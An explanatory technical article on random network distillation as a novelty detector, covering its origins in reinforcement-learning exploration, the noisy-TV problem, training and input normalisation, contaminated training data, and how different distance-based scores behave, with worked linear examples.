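# Random network distillation as a novelty detector

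## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by prediction error

Random network distillation (RND) measures how unfamiliar an input is, using two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on a set of ordinary examples. The second network usually matches the first well on inputs that resemble those examples and less well on others, so the size of the mismatch serves as a novelty score. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to make game-playing programs explore. Other researchers have since used the same score to pick out odd images and to warn of failing robots.

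### The task and its vocabulary

The detector can be trained only on benign data, meaning observations that someone has accepted as normal. A robotics team, for instance, can record thousands of successful runs but cannot list every way a run might go wrong. The detector must give each new observation a score, which should be higher the less the observation resembles the benign data.

An observation is in-distribution if it is drawn from the same probability distribution as the benign data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The detector receives only the observation, so its score is a guess about which distribution the observation came from.

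Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call detecting out-of-distribution inputs critical for deploying machine learning safely. They write that most detectors built on an already trained model rely on the model's confidence or on estimates of how probable its internal features are, often under restrictive assumptions about the data. RND needs neither a classifier nor a probability model.

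What it does need is a pair of encoders. An encoder is a network that maps an observation to a vector of numbers, its embedding: an image goes in, and a list of perhaps 512 numbers comes out. To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length $k$, one can take the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching entries:

$$\text{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(a_j-b_j)^2 .$$

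Training a detector requires only normal data, but evaluating it also requires OOD examples. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. At 0.9, one pair in ten is ranked in the wrong order. Because AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, it doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. A detector with an excellent AUROC will still raise constant false alarms if its operator sets the threshold too low.

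### Why error tracks familiarity

RND relies on the observation that neural networks tend to make much smaller errors on inputs similar to their training examples. Burda and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to mimic a random one on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the second digit's share while keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros represented situations met many times, and the second digit represented rare ones. The MSE on fresh images of the second digit fell steadily as that digit became more common in training, so a very rare class produced a larger error than a less rare one.

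Prediction error tends to be higher on unfamiliar inputs, but not always, and MNIST is an easy case. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points around a circle and found that the empty middle, far from every training point, received novelty scores as low as those on the circle.

Unfamiliarity is only one cause of prediction error. If a network must predict the toss of a fair coin, coded 0 or 1, its best answer is 0.5. This gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, and training on more tosses will not reduce it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and falls as data is added, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or in the sensors and remains even with infinite data. The uncertainty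 about the coin is purely aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the rare digit in the MNIST test is mostly epistemic.

Burda and colleagues add two more sources of error to these two. One is misspecification, where the model lacks information that the prediction requires or belongs to a class too limited to fit the answer. The other is learning dynamics, where training fails to find the best model in the class. Only the epistemic part of the error measures novelty, and the error value alone does not show how much of it is epistemic. Much of the early history of the idea concerns the confusion of epistemic error with the other kinds.

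### From visit counts to prediction errors

That history belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Random actions suffice if rewards are plentiful. If the first reward lies hundreds of correct moves away, the agent may never find it, and it has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, which replaces the environment's reward $e_t$ at time $t$ with

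$$r_t = e_t + i_t ,$$

where $i_t$ should be large in new situations and small in well-known ones.

When there are few possible states, an agent can measure novelty by counting its visits to each one. Earlier work used bonuses of $1/n(s)$ and $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. The second bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But counting fails when observations are camera images or game screens, because almost none recur exactly and nearly every count stays at zero or one.

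Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, fixed this with pseudo-counts. They fitted a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is, and derived a count from it, so a screen the agent has never seen can have a positive count if it resembles screens the agent has seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes another fix, which maps each state to a short hash code and counts how often each code occurs. Both methods need an extra component, either a density model or a suitable hash function. Burda and colleagues also found that many exploration methods of the time, including pseudo-counts, were hard to scale to large numbers of parallel environments.

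The other line of work dispenses with counts and uses prediction error directly. By the account of Schmidhuber (2010), it goes back to 1990, when he rewarded a controller in proportion to the errors of its world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. In the usual modern form, the model receives the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation $x_{t+1}$, or an embedding $\phi(x_{t+1})$ of it. The bonus is the squared L2 distance between prediction and outcome:

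$$i_t = \lVert g(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert_2^2 .$$

When the next observation can be predicted, the model $g$ improves in a region as the agent gathers experience there. The bonus then shrinks, and the agent does better by moving on.

### The noisy TV

A television showing static would trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. No model can predict the next frame, so the error never declines and the agent receives the full bonus for as long as it watches. This thought experiment is called the "noisy TV" problem. It is worse than slow learning because a better model does not remove it.

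Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, explain why a prediction-error bonus can draw an agent to randomness. If the bonus is the surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t,a_t)$, of which squared error is a special case, then even when the model predicts the exact probabilities, the average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness. The agent therefore always has an incentive to seek out the most random transitions it can find.

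They also tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was in the room farthest from the start. The agent had an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests how unpredictable inputs affect an agent rewarded with raw prediction error. The agent moves through a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows it 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed pattern. In the right half, the pixels are random on every visit, with black and white equally likely. The best possible prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an L2 error (unsquared) of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$ that training can't reduce. The agent ended up spending all its time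 in the right half. After 35,000 steps, its model still had an average error of 7.11 on the left half, which it could have learned, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

The trap can occur without an actual television. Burda and colleagues ran Atari games with "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore cannot know whether its next step will carry it across, and the two outcomes look completely different. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation settled into moving back and forth over such a boundary. Partial observability can have the same effect without any randomness, because whatever the model cannot infer from its inputs acts as noise.

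One answer is to reward improvement in prediction, since static never becomes more predictable. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed a version of this that rewards growth in the reliability of the model's predictions. The principle is sound, but improvement is hard to measure. Burda and colleagues judged that such methods needed too much computation to scale. In the grid test, a simple version that compares the error just before and just after one training step scored 2.94, worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in single measurements. Their method, which learns to estimate the unavoidable error and subtracts it, scored 1.86.

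### A question with a fixed answer

RND's predictor takes an observation $x$ that has already arrived and predicts the output $f(x)$ of a fixed random network for that same $x$, instead of forecasting the next observation. This target is a deterministic function of the input, which removes the aleatoric part of the error. Even if $x$ is a frame of random static, $f(x)$ is the same vector every time that frame appears.

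Using a random network's output as the prediction target also deals with misspecification. The designer picks the random network, so they can make sure the predictor is able to represent it, for example by giving both the same architecture. The predictor also receives all the information that determines the output. The remaining error is epistemic or due to imperfect training. The specific target does not matter much. Even predicting a constant zero can work as a source of bonuses, as Burda and colleagues note of earlier work, because an untrained network gets that wrong too until it has been trained on similar inputs.

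Later tests do not support the claim in OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". A fixed target makes the correct output for each input deterministic, but the inputs themselves can still be random. With 200 random pixels there are $2^{200}$ possible frames, so the agent practically never sees the same one twice, and the predictor has to learn to match the random network across all of them. The predictor's error can be reduced in principle, but this may take far more data than the agent will ever collect.

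In the grid test, the outcome depended on what RND received as input. When Bhaskara and Wang gave it the pixels, the agent's final error was 6.84, and it was almost as badly trapped as the agent rewarded with raw prediction error. When they gave it the cell's coordinates, which contain no noise, the final error was 2.22. That is no clear gain over random movement (2.35, with a wide spread between runs), though random movement works well on a grid without obstacles.

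Evidence from a continuous control task is more favorable to RND. Hou and colleagues modified MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, so that one extra action freezes the car and returns a random observation. RND's coverage of the possible states fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, with a large spread over five runs (around 15 and 10 points, respectively). The coverage of a method that predicts the next observation in a learned feature space fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. RND therefore lost much less coverage than next-observation prediction, but it had explored only half as much without the noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with an agent that pursues a given goal and uses no novelty bonus. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times more of each episode in the room with the noisy television.

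If normal observations contain a large random component, such as heavy sensor noise, their scores may stay high however long the predictor trains, which narrows the margin between them and real anomalies. Using clean inputs, or embeddings that discard the noise, avoids much of this problem.

### Two networks, one distance, one threshold

A monitor treats high prediction error as a warning, whereas an exploring agent seeks it out. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error to hold a language model back from responses far outside its training data. The paper acknowledges that researchers have disputed how well RND works for this purpose.

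In outline, the method runs as follows.

1. Fix the target $f$, an encoder with random weights that never change.
2. Train the predictor $\hat f$, a second encoder, to minimise the squared L2 distance $\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert_2^2$, averaged over the benign data.
3. For a new observation $x$, compute the residual distance $d(x)=\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert_2$, here the plain L2 distance, neither squared nor averaged.
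4. Raise an alarm if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The threshold has to be set from data because the distance has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the distance is unnormalised, unlike a visit count, and that how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on how the network learns. A distance of 0.3 could indicate an unfamiliar input for one pair of networks but be normal for another. The threshold is usually set by reference to a calibration set of benign data kept out of training, which shows what distances the trained pair produces on new but normal inputs.

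## How the predictor learns to copy a fixed random encoder

Training the predictor is ordinary supervised learning, except that no person supplies the labels. The label for each benign observation is the vector that the target outputs for it.

### The training loop

The designer first draws random weights for both encoders, independently of each other, and freezes the target's. Training then goes as follows.

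1. Take a small random batch of benign observations and normalise each one: subtract the mean of each input dimension, divide by its standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.
2. Pass each normalised observation $x$ through both encoders to get $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights.
3. Compute the squared L2 distance between the two outputs and average it over the batch.
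4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces this average. The target's weights stay as they are.
5. Repeat with new batches, and stop when the error on held-out benign observations no longer falls.

Over a dataset of $n$ benign observations, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat f(x_i;\theta)-f(x_i)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}\bigl(\hat f(x_i;\theta)-f(x_i)\bigr),$$

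where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the predictor's outputs at $x_i$ with respect to its weights. The target enters only through the fixed vectors $f(x_i)$. If the predictor matches all of them, the gradient is zero and training stops changing anything, whatever the two encoders do on other inputs.

Published versions of the loss differ by constant factors. Jeong and colleagues divide by the number of outputs, while Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, sum over the training images. These factors rescale the gradient without changing which weights minimize the loss. The rescaling matters for plain gradient descent but much less for Adam, a variant that adjusts its step size to the size of recent gradients. Burda and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001.

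*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) trains the predictor on a fixed dataset, as a monitor would, but runs for a preset number of steps instead of using held-out error to decide when to stop. Burda and colleagues' original exploration method has no stopping step because the agent keeps producing new data. The agent plays 128 copies of a game for 128 steps each, collects a bonus for every observation from the current predictor, and only then trains the predictor. Burda and colleagues deliberately slow the predictor's learning by training it on a random quarter of these observations, or about 3% when they use 1,024 copies of the game. This keeps the bonus from disappearing before the agent can use it, so a monitor with clean training data doesn't need the slowdown.

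Both original encoders begin with the convolutional layers of a standard 2015 Atari-playing network, which slide small filters across the image, and end with dense layers, which connect every input to every output. Burda and colleagues give the exact layer sizes only in their code. Each encoder receives a single greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, although the network that chooses the agent's actions receives the last four. The bonus therefore reflects how unusual a still image is and cannot detect unusual movement between ordinary-looking frames.

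Nothing in the loop is specific to images. *Deep Graph-level Anomaly Detection by Glocal Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges and can represent molecules, for example. The target and predictor are graph networks with the same three-layer architecture. One part of the loss compares their embeddings of the whole graph. The other averages the squared distance between their embeddings of each node, so that one odd node in an otherwise ordinary graph still adds to the error. On the DD dataset, removing the node part lowered AUROC from 0.805 to 0.528, but on three other datasets the whole-graph part alone did better than the combination.

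### Why a frozen network needs normalised inputs

Written out for input dimension $j$, step 1 is

$$\tilde x_j=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\,-5,\,5\right),$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension. Burda and colleagues call this whitening, though full whitening would also remove correlations between dimensions.

Most neural networks train better on normalised inputs, but a trainable network can partly compensate for bad scaling by learning larger weights for small, informative inputs. The target network's weights are fixed, so it cannot adjust to badly scaled inputs.

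Suppose a robot reports a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.003 radians and a motor speed with a standard deviation of 200 revolutions per minute. The target's random weights on the two inputs are of similar size, so its output depends almost entirely on motor speed. If the joint is ten standard deviations (0.03 radians) out of place, the target's output barely changes, and training has not pushed the predictor to learn anything about the joint. After normalisation, both inputs have a standard deviation of about 1, and the misplaced joint's reading is clipped from 10 to 5.

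The inputs as a whole can also be badly scaled. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalisation, the target's embedding may have extremely low variance and carry little information about the input. The predictor can then reach a tiny loss by outputting nearly the same vector every time, so its error will also be small on novel inputs.

In announcing the method, OpenAI listed avoiding saturated features, meaning units stuck at one end of their range, among the details its developers had to get right. OpenAI reported that such details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and one that could pass the first level. The post doesn't separate the effect of normalisation from that of the other changes, which included bug fixes.

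Before training begins, Burda and colleagues let an agent take random actions for a while to get initial values for the mean and standard deviation, which they then update as new data arrives. CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)*, a compact reimplementation, keeps the random-action step. PyTorch's *RNDTransform*, a ready-made component for reinforcement learning, also uses running statistics by default and clips at 5.

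Running statistics suit an agent whose surroundings change as it explores, but they are a poor fit for a monitor. When $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ change, the same raw observation is normalised to a different input and produces a different target output, so the target is no longer a fixed function of the raw observation. A persistent fault would also pull the mean towards itself and look less unusual over time. It is safer to compute the statistics once from the benign data and then keep them fixed. PyTorch's component allows this because users can switch off its normalisation and supply inputs they have already normalised.

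Normalisation also has side effects. Clipping makes a reading 6 standard deviations above the mean identical to one 600 above it. A pixel that is black in nearly every benign image has a tiny standard deviation, so a faint grey there can count as an extreme value. This sensitivity is useful if a change in that pixel is meaningful, but it causes false alarms if the grey appears only because the camera has warmed up.

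### What the predictor memorises

Training an RND predictor adjusts its weights until its output is close to the target's at the benign training points. Its output on other inputs is a by-product of this training. The predictor stores no observations, and it has the same number of weights after training on a hundred images as after a million. A nearest-neighbour detector, by contrast, keeps its examples and measures how far each new input lies from them.

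A network with two weights is enough to show where the novelty signal comes from. Let the target be $f(x)=|x|$, which a small network can compute as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Let the predictor be

$$\hat f(x)=a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x),$$

with random starting weights, say $a=0.6$ and $b=0.3$. If all the benign observations are positive, the second term is zero on every one of them. The weight $b$ has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent never changes it, while $a$ moves to 1. The trained predictor is now right about every positive number. At $x=-2$ it outputs 0.6 where the target outputs 2, a residual distance of 1.4 (neither squared nor averaged).

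That distance comes from the random initialisation of a part of the network that the benign data never activated. The same predictor is still exactly right at $x=1{,}000{,}000$, even if no benign observation was larger than 10. An input far from the training data produces an error only if the encoder's output for it depends on something the predictor did not learn. In real encoders, most weights affect both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the separation is much less clean than in this example.

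### The errors that remain

RND's design removes randomness and misspecification as sources of prediction error, which leaves too little data and learning dynamics.

The reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, can also serve as a novelty score. As in RND, the target is a deterministic function of the input, so randomness in the target doesn't add to the error. Misspecification still may, because the compressed version may not have room for all the detail. When Burda and colleagues used reconstruction error as the bonus and kept everything else the same, the agent did worse than with RND but better than with no bonus. This fits their account of misspecification, though an autoencoder differs from RND in other ways that could also explain the gap.

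How much benign data RND needs depends on how varied normal operation is, but a modest amount can be enough. When Ma and colleagues cut their training sets by 95%, performance stayed similar on nearly all of the six datasets they tried.

OpenAI's announcement lists only three sources of prediction error and omits learning dynamics, the source a monitor's operator will encounter first. If training ends too early or the learning rate is wrong, the error is high on all observations, including benign ones, which makes the extra error on a novel input harder to see. Held-out benign data offers a partial check, because if further training lowers the error on it, some of that error came from learning dynamics.

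In practice the two remaining sources are hard to separate. Take the two-weight predictor again and suppose that 99% of the training observations are $x=1$ and 1% are $x=-1$. The loss becomes

$$L=0.99\,(a-1)^2+0.01\,(b-1)^2 .$$

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error on the common input by 0.802 and the error on the rare one by 0.998. After 100 steps, the common-input error is almost zero, while the rare-input error is still at 82% of its starting value. After 2,000 steps, the rare-input error is down to 2%. It therefore depends on both how rare the input is and how long training lasts. If $x=-1$ had never appeared, training would not have reduced the error on it.

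### The MNIST test

In the MNIST experiment, training on some images of the second digit also lowered the predictor's error on images of that digit that were not in the training set. This was not guaranteed, because real images of a rare class differ from one another. Burda and colleagues repeated the test with different second digits and plotted a curve for each.

Each additional image of the second digit replaced a zero, so the improvement cannot be explained by a larger training set. The lower error also reflects what the predictor learned about the digit in general, not just its fit to particular images.

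The test suits an exploring agent better than a monitor. The curves show the error falling gradually as inputs become familiar, which is how an exploration bonus should behave. A monitor's scores must clearly separate unfamiliar inputs from normal ones. The published curves show the error only on the second digit, not on held-out zeros, so they are not enough to compute an AUROC or a false-alarm rate.

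### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

Burda and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful optimiser might undermine their method by finding a predictor that matches the target on every possible input, which would make every novelty score zero. Such a predictor exists if the two encoders share an architecture, since it could simply have the target's weights. Choosing a predictor that can represent the target removes misspecification, but it also makes a perfect copy possible.

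They respond with an experiment on MNIST, in which standard gradient-based training did not overgeneralise in this way. The gradient formula above suggests why. Training directly pushes the predictor to agree with the target only on the benign data. Large networks usually have many weight settings that fit a given training set, and few of them reproduce the target on all inputs. In the two-weight example, a perfect copy requires $b=1$, but positive observations never move $b$ from 0.3.

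This is a reason to doubt that the predictor will copy the target perfectly. It can still fit the target well over a region much larger than the benign data, as it did for large positive numbers in the example. One experiment on handwritten digits cannot rule this out for other data, and Jeong and colleagues have since shown it happening.

### Anomalies in the training data

The loss is computed the same way for every training observation, so if an anomaly gets into a monitor's benign training data, the predictor learns to match the target on it too. The error then tends to decrease on other anomalies of the same kind, as it did on the second digit in the MNIST experiment, so the monitor is more likely to miss them.

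*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that training sets assumed to be clean often contain undetected anomalies, and that studies of the problem typically consider contamination rates of up to 20%. For example, a robotics team that labels a run successful whenever the robot finishes the task may include runs in its training set where the gripper slipped and recovered.

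Unlabelled anomalies in the training data can severely harm related detectors. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) studies a method that scores an input by the length of the network's output vector. Training pushes that length towards zero at every training point. Over 57 datasets with unlabelled anomalies in the training data, the standard version lost much of its performance and fell behind every classical method in the comparison. RND has the same weakness because its loss pushes the prediction error towards zero at every training point.

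Yet when Ma and colleagues raised the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 16% on six datasets, the AUROC of their graph version of RND barely changed. The AUROC of a competing detector, which learns a compact region around the normal data, fell a lot on two of them. Their explanation is that RND's predictor learns all the patterns in the training data but learns frequent ones better, so anomalies still stand out as long as they are rarer than the normal patterns. The two-weight example behaves the same way if training stops early enough.

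This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to contamination than it looks. With clean training data, the method's AUROC was only between 0.55 and 0.64 on three of the six datasets, so contamination could not lower it much. The stability on a fourth dataset, AIDS, means more because the AUROC there was 0.992. The explanation also requires each kind of anomaly to be rare compared with normal behaviour, which may not be true of real data. One fault that makes up 16% of the runs is a bigger problem than sixteen different faults that make up 1% each, especially if normal operation consists of many behaviours that are individually rarer than that one fault.

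*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Random Distances* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2019) reports results for RND on 14 tabular datasets in which anomalies made up 0.17% to 13.99% of the data. The AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.981 and did not follow the share of anomalies in any simple way. RND scored 0.975 on a network-intrusion dataset with 6.43% anomalies and 0.685 on another dataset with 1.38%. The kind of anomaly evidently mattered more than the share, but a comparison across unrelated datasets can't show how each result would have changed with training data free of anomalies.

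Contamination can also do harm before training starts, by distorting the normalisation. If 999 sensor readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a single corrupt reading of 1,000 raises the standard deviation of the whole set to about 32. A later reading of 10, which should have hit the clipping limit, then enters the encoders at about 0.3. Checking the benign data for absurd values before computing $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ takes little effort and prevents this.

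Subtler anomalies need another approach, such as using the detector to clean its own training data. Wang and colleagues do this with a method that combines RND's loss with a second task, predicting how similar pairs of observations are after a random projection. They repeatedly drop the 5% of observations that look most anomalous, because they found that anomalies otherwise biased the model heavily. The method beat plain RND on 12 of the 14 datasets, although the second task may account for much of the improvement.

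Choosing how much to drop is the difficult part. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that most robust methods require the exact share of anomalies in advance, which an operator with unlabelled data rarely knows. Dropping too little leaves anomalies in, while dropping too much removes legitimate but rare behaviour, such as a robot's recovery from a nudge, so the finished monitor will raise an alarm whenever that behaviour occurs. For a dataset of a few thousand runs, a person can review the highest-scoring 5% and decide which to discard.

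## The L2 distance between the two outputs

Both encoders are fixed after training. For a new observation $x$, the error vector $e(x)=\hat f(x)-f(x)$ has one entry for each of the $K$ outputs, and the novelty score reduces this vector to a single number.

### Forms of the score

The plain distance is the Euclidean norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add up this distance over a short window of time to warn that a robot is about to fail, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also uses this norm but trains two RND pairs, one on successful runs and one on failed runs, and its score is the success pair's distance minus the failure pair's distance. Training the second pair requires recorded failures, which most users of RND do not have.

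Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use the squared norm. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, divide the squared norm by $K$, as Jeong and colleagues do. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses half the squared norm as a reward for an exploring agent. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Jeong and colleagues also take the logarithm of one plus the score, because raw scores vary so much between tasks that a suitable weight for them is hard to find.

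| Score | Formula | Value for the errors (3, 0, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | $\lVert e\rVert_2$ | 5 |
| Squared norm | $\lVert e\rVert_2^2$ | 25 |
| Half the squared norm | $\tfrac12\lVert e\rVert_2^2$ | 12.5 |
| Mean square over $K$ outputs | $\tfrac1K\lVert e\rVert_2^2$ | 6.25 |
| Logarithm of one plus the mean square | $\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac1K\lVert e\rVert_2^2\right)$ | 1.98 |

The formulas in papers are more reliable than the names given to them. Burda and colleagues call the squared norm "MSE" without dividing by the number of outputs, while Zanger and colleagues
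use the word "sum" for an expression that does divide by it. With 512 outputs, the sum is 512 times the mean.

Some systems also divide the score by a running standard deviation, but they compute it from different quantities. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* uses the training loss, tracked while the predictor is learning. Burda and colleagues use the agent's returns, meaning its accumulated future bonuses. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* also subtracts the running mean of the rewards, so an observation with a below-average error gets a negative reward.

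Dividing every score by the same constant only changes the units. A running divisor, like running input statistics, is a drawback for a monitor because identical observations get different scores as it changes. In the *Anti-Exploration* experiments, the divided score on actions from the training set rose slightly during training because the standard deviation used as the divisor was shrinking. A monitor's operator should therefore freeze the divisor too.

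### What squaring changes

For a single input, using the norm or its square makes no difference to detection. Distances are never negative, so squaring $d$ preserves the ranking of inputs and therefore the AUROC. The threshold $d>\tau$ also flags the same inputs as $d^2>\tau^2$. The same is true of halving the score, dividing it by $K$ or taking its logarithm, provided the operator converts the threshold too.

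Squaring the distances can change which of two averages over several inputs is larger. Suppose one robot's last four observations had plain distances of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another's had 1, 1, 1 and 7. The plain distances average 3 for the first robot and 2.5 for the second, so the first looks worse. The squared distances average 9 and 13, so the second looks worse. Squaring gives a brief spike more weight relative to a moderate error that persists.

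Römer and colleagues argue that current robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions) can often cope with a brief unfamiliar moment, but that several in a row are likely to cause errors that build on each other. A sum of plain distances fits that argument better than a sum of squares. If the danger is a single catastrophic frame, averaging either the distances or their squares dilutes that frame's contribution, and the maximum over the window would be a better choice.

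Subtracting one distance from another has the same problem even for a single input. With the two-pair score of *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, an input with distances 3 (success pair) and 1 (failure pair) scores 2, and an input with distances 6 and 5 scores 1. Squaring the distances first would change the scores to 8 and 11, which reverses the ranking. It would not change the sign of any score, since $a^2-b^2$ has the same sign as $a-b$ for positive distances.

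Squaring also affects training. The gradient of the squared norm shrinks in proportion to the error, so observations the predictor already matches have little influence on the next step. The gradient of the plain norm with respect to the outputs has length 1 however small the error is. Römer and colleagues train on the plain norm, so a badly matched observation has no more influence on the outputs than a nearly matched one. If the predictor can fit all the benign data exactly, both losses reach zero at the same weights. If it cannot, the squared loss penalizes large individual errors more heavily relative to small ones.

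### A linear example

With linear encoders, we can work out exactly what the score responds to. Let each input have two coordinates, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The target computes $Wx$ and the predictor computes $Vx$, where $W$ and $V$ are $K \times 2$ matrices. Neither has a bias term, and every initial weight is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The benign data consist of two points, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$.

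Write $w_1,w_2$ for the columns of $W$ and $v_1,v_2$ for those of $V$. The error is $v_1-w_1$ at the point $(1,0)$ and $2(v_1-w_1)$ at $(2,0)$. The average squared distance is therefore

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert v_1-w_1\rVert_2^2+4\lVert v_1-w_1\rVert_2^2\right)=2.5\,\lVert v_1-w_1\rVert_2^2 .$$

Its gradient with respect to $v_1$ is $5(v_1-w_1)$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the gap between $v_1$ and $w_1$, and about a thousandth of the gap is left after ten steps. The gradient with respect to $v_2$ is zero, so that column stays at its initial value.

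After training, $v_1=w_1$, and the difference between target and predictor at any input is

$$Wx-Vx=(w_2-v_2)\,x_2=(W-V_0)\,x_\perp ,$$

where $V_0$ is the predictor's initial matrix and $x_\perp=(0,x_2)$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training data. The span is the set of all points one can reach by scaling and adding training points, here the first axis. Each entry of $W-V_0$ is the difference of two independent draws with variance 1, so it has mean 0 and variance 2. The expected mean square over the outputs is

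$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\lVert Wx-Vx\rVert_2^2\right]=2\,\lVert x_\perp\rVert_2^2=2x_2^2 .$$

The mean squared difference between the two outputs is 2 for the input $(1,1)$, 0.02 for $(1,0.1)$ and 0 for $(10,0)$. The plain L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of outputs, $K$, so with 512 outputs it would be about $\sqrt{512\times 2}=32$ at $(1,1)$.

The input $(10,0)$ lies eight units from the nearest training point, farther than either of the other inputs, but its score is zero. Training reduced its expected mean square from 200 to zero because a linear target's value at $(10,0)$ is five times its value at $(2,0)$, where the predictor matches the target. At $(1,1)$, training lowered the expected mean square only from 4 to 2. The training data contain no information about how the target responds to the second coordinate, so the predictor still uses its random initial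 weights for that coordinate.

The score thus measures how far the target's output is from the value the predictor learns from the training data, which depends on the kind of function the predictor can learn. This differs from the distance to the nearest training point, though the two sometimes give the same ranking. For example, both are larger at $(1,1)$ than at $(1,0.1)$.

If the benign data also include $(1,0.1)$, the three points span the whole plane, the predictor converges to $V=W$, and every input gets a score of zero. Similarly, *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear classifier trained to imitate another one, starting from zero weights, recovers its teacher's exact weights if there are at least as many data points as input dimensions.

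Convergence is slow, though. With the same learning rate, the error along a direction very close to the second axis is still 57% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and falls to 0.4% only after 10,000. The detector still works in the meantime because the benign data vary so little in that direction. A linear pair trained to convergence on noisy data would be useless as a detector, since even a little noise in every coordinate makes the data span the space.

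### What a non-linear network changes

Gradient descent changed $V$ only along the first axis because the gradient of a linear output with respect to its weights is the input. In a non-linear encoder, the output's gradient with respect to all the weights takes the place of the input. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) proves that, for any loss, the loss gradient on an example is a combination of the gradients of the network's outputs at that example. Each step of plain gradient descent can therefore move the weights only along combinations of the output gradients at the current training inputs.

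These gradients change during training and overlap to different degrees. The gradient at a new input usually lies only partly in the span of the training inputs' gradients, so training tends to reduce the error at that input without removing it. The division between learned and unlearned directions is therefore gradual, and the architecture affects where the error remains.

The architecture matters a great deal, as the two-weight predictor for $|x|$ showed. That predictor uses ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. After training on positive numbers, it was exact at 1,000,000 but wrong at $-2$. A linear predictor trained on the same numbers to match a linear target would be exact at both. Adding biases can also give distant inputs a positive score, because an encoder's outputs then no longer grow in proportion to its input.

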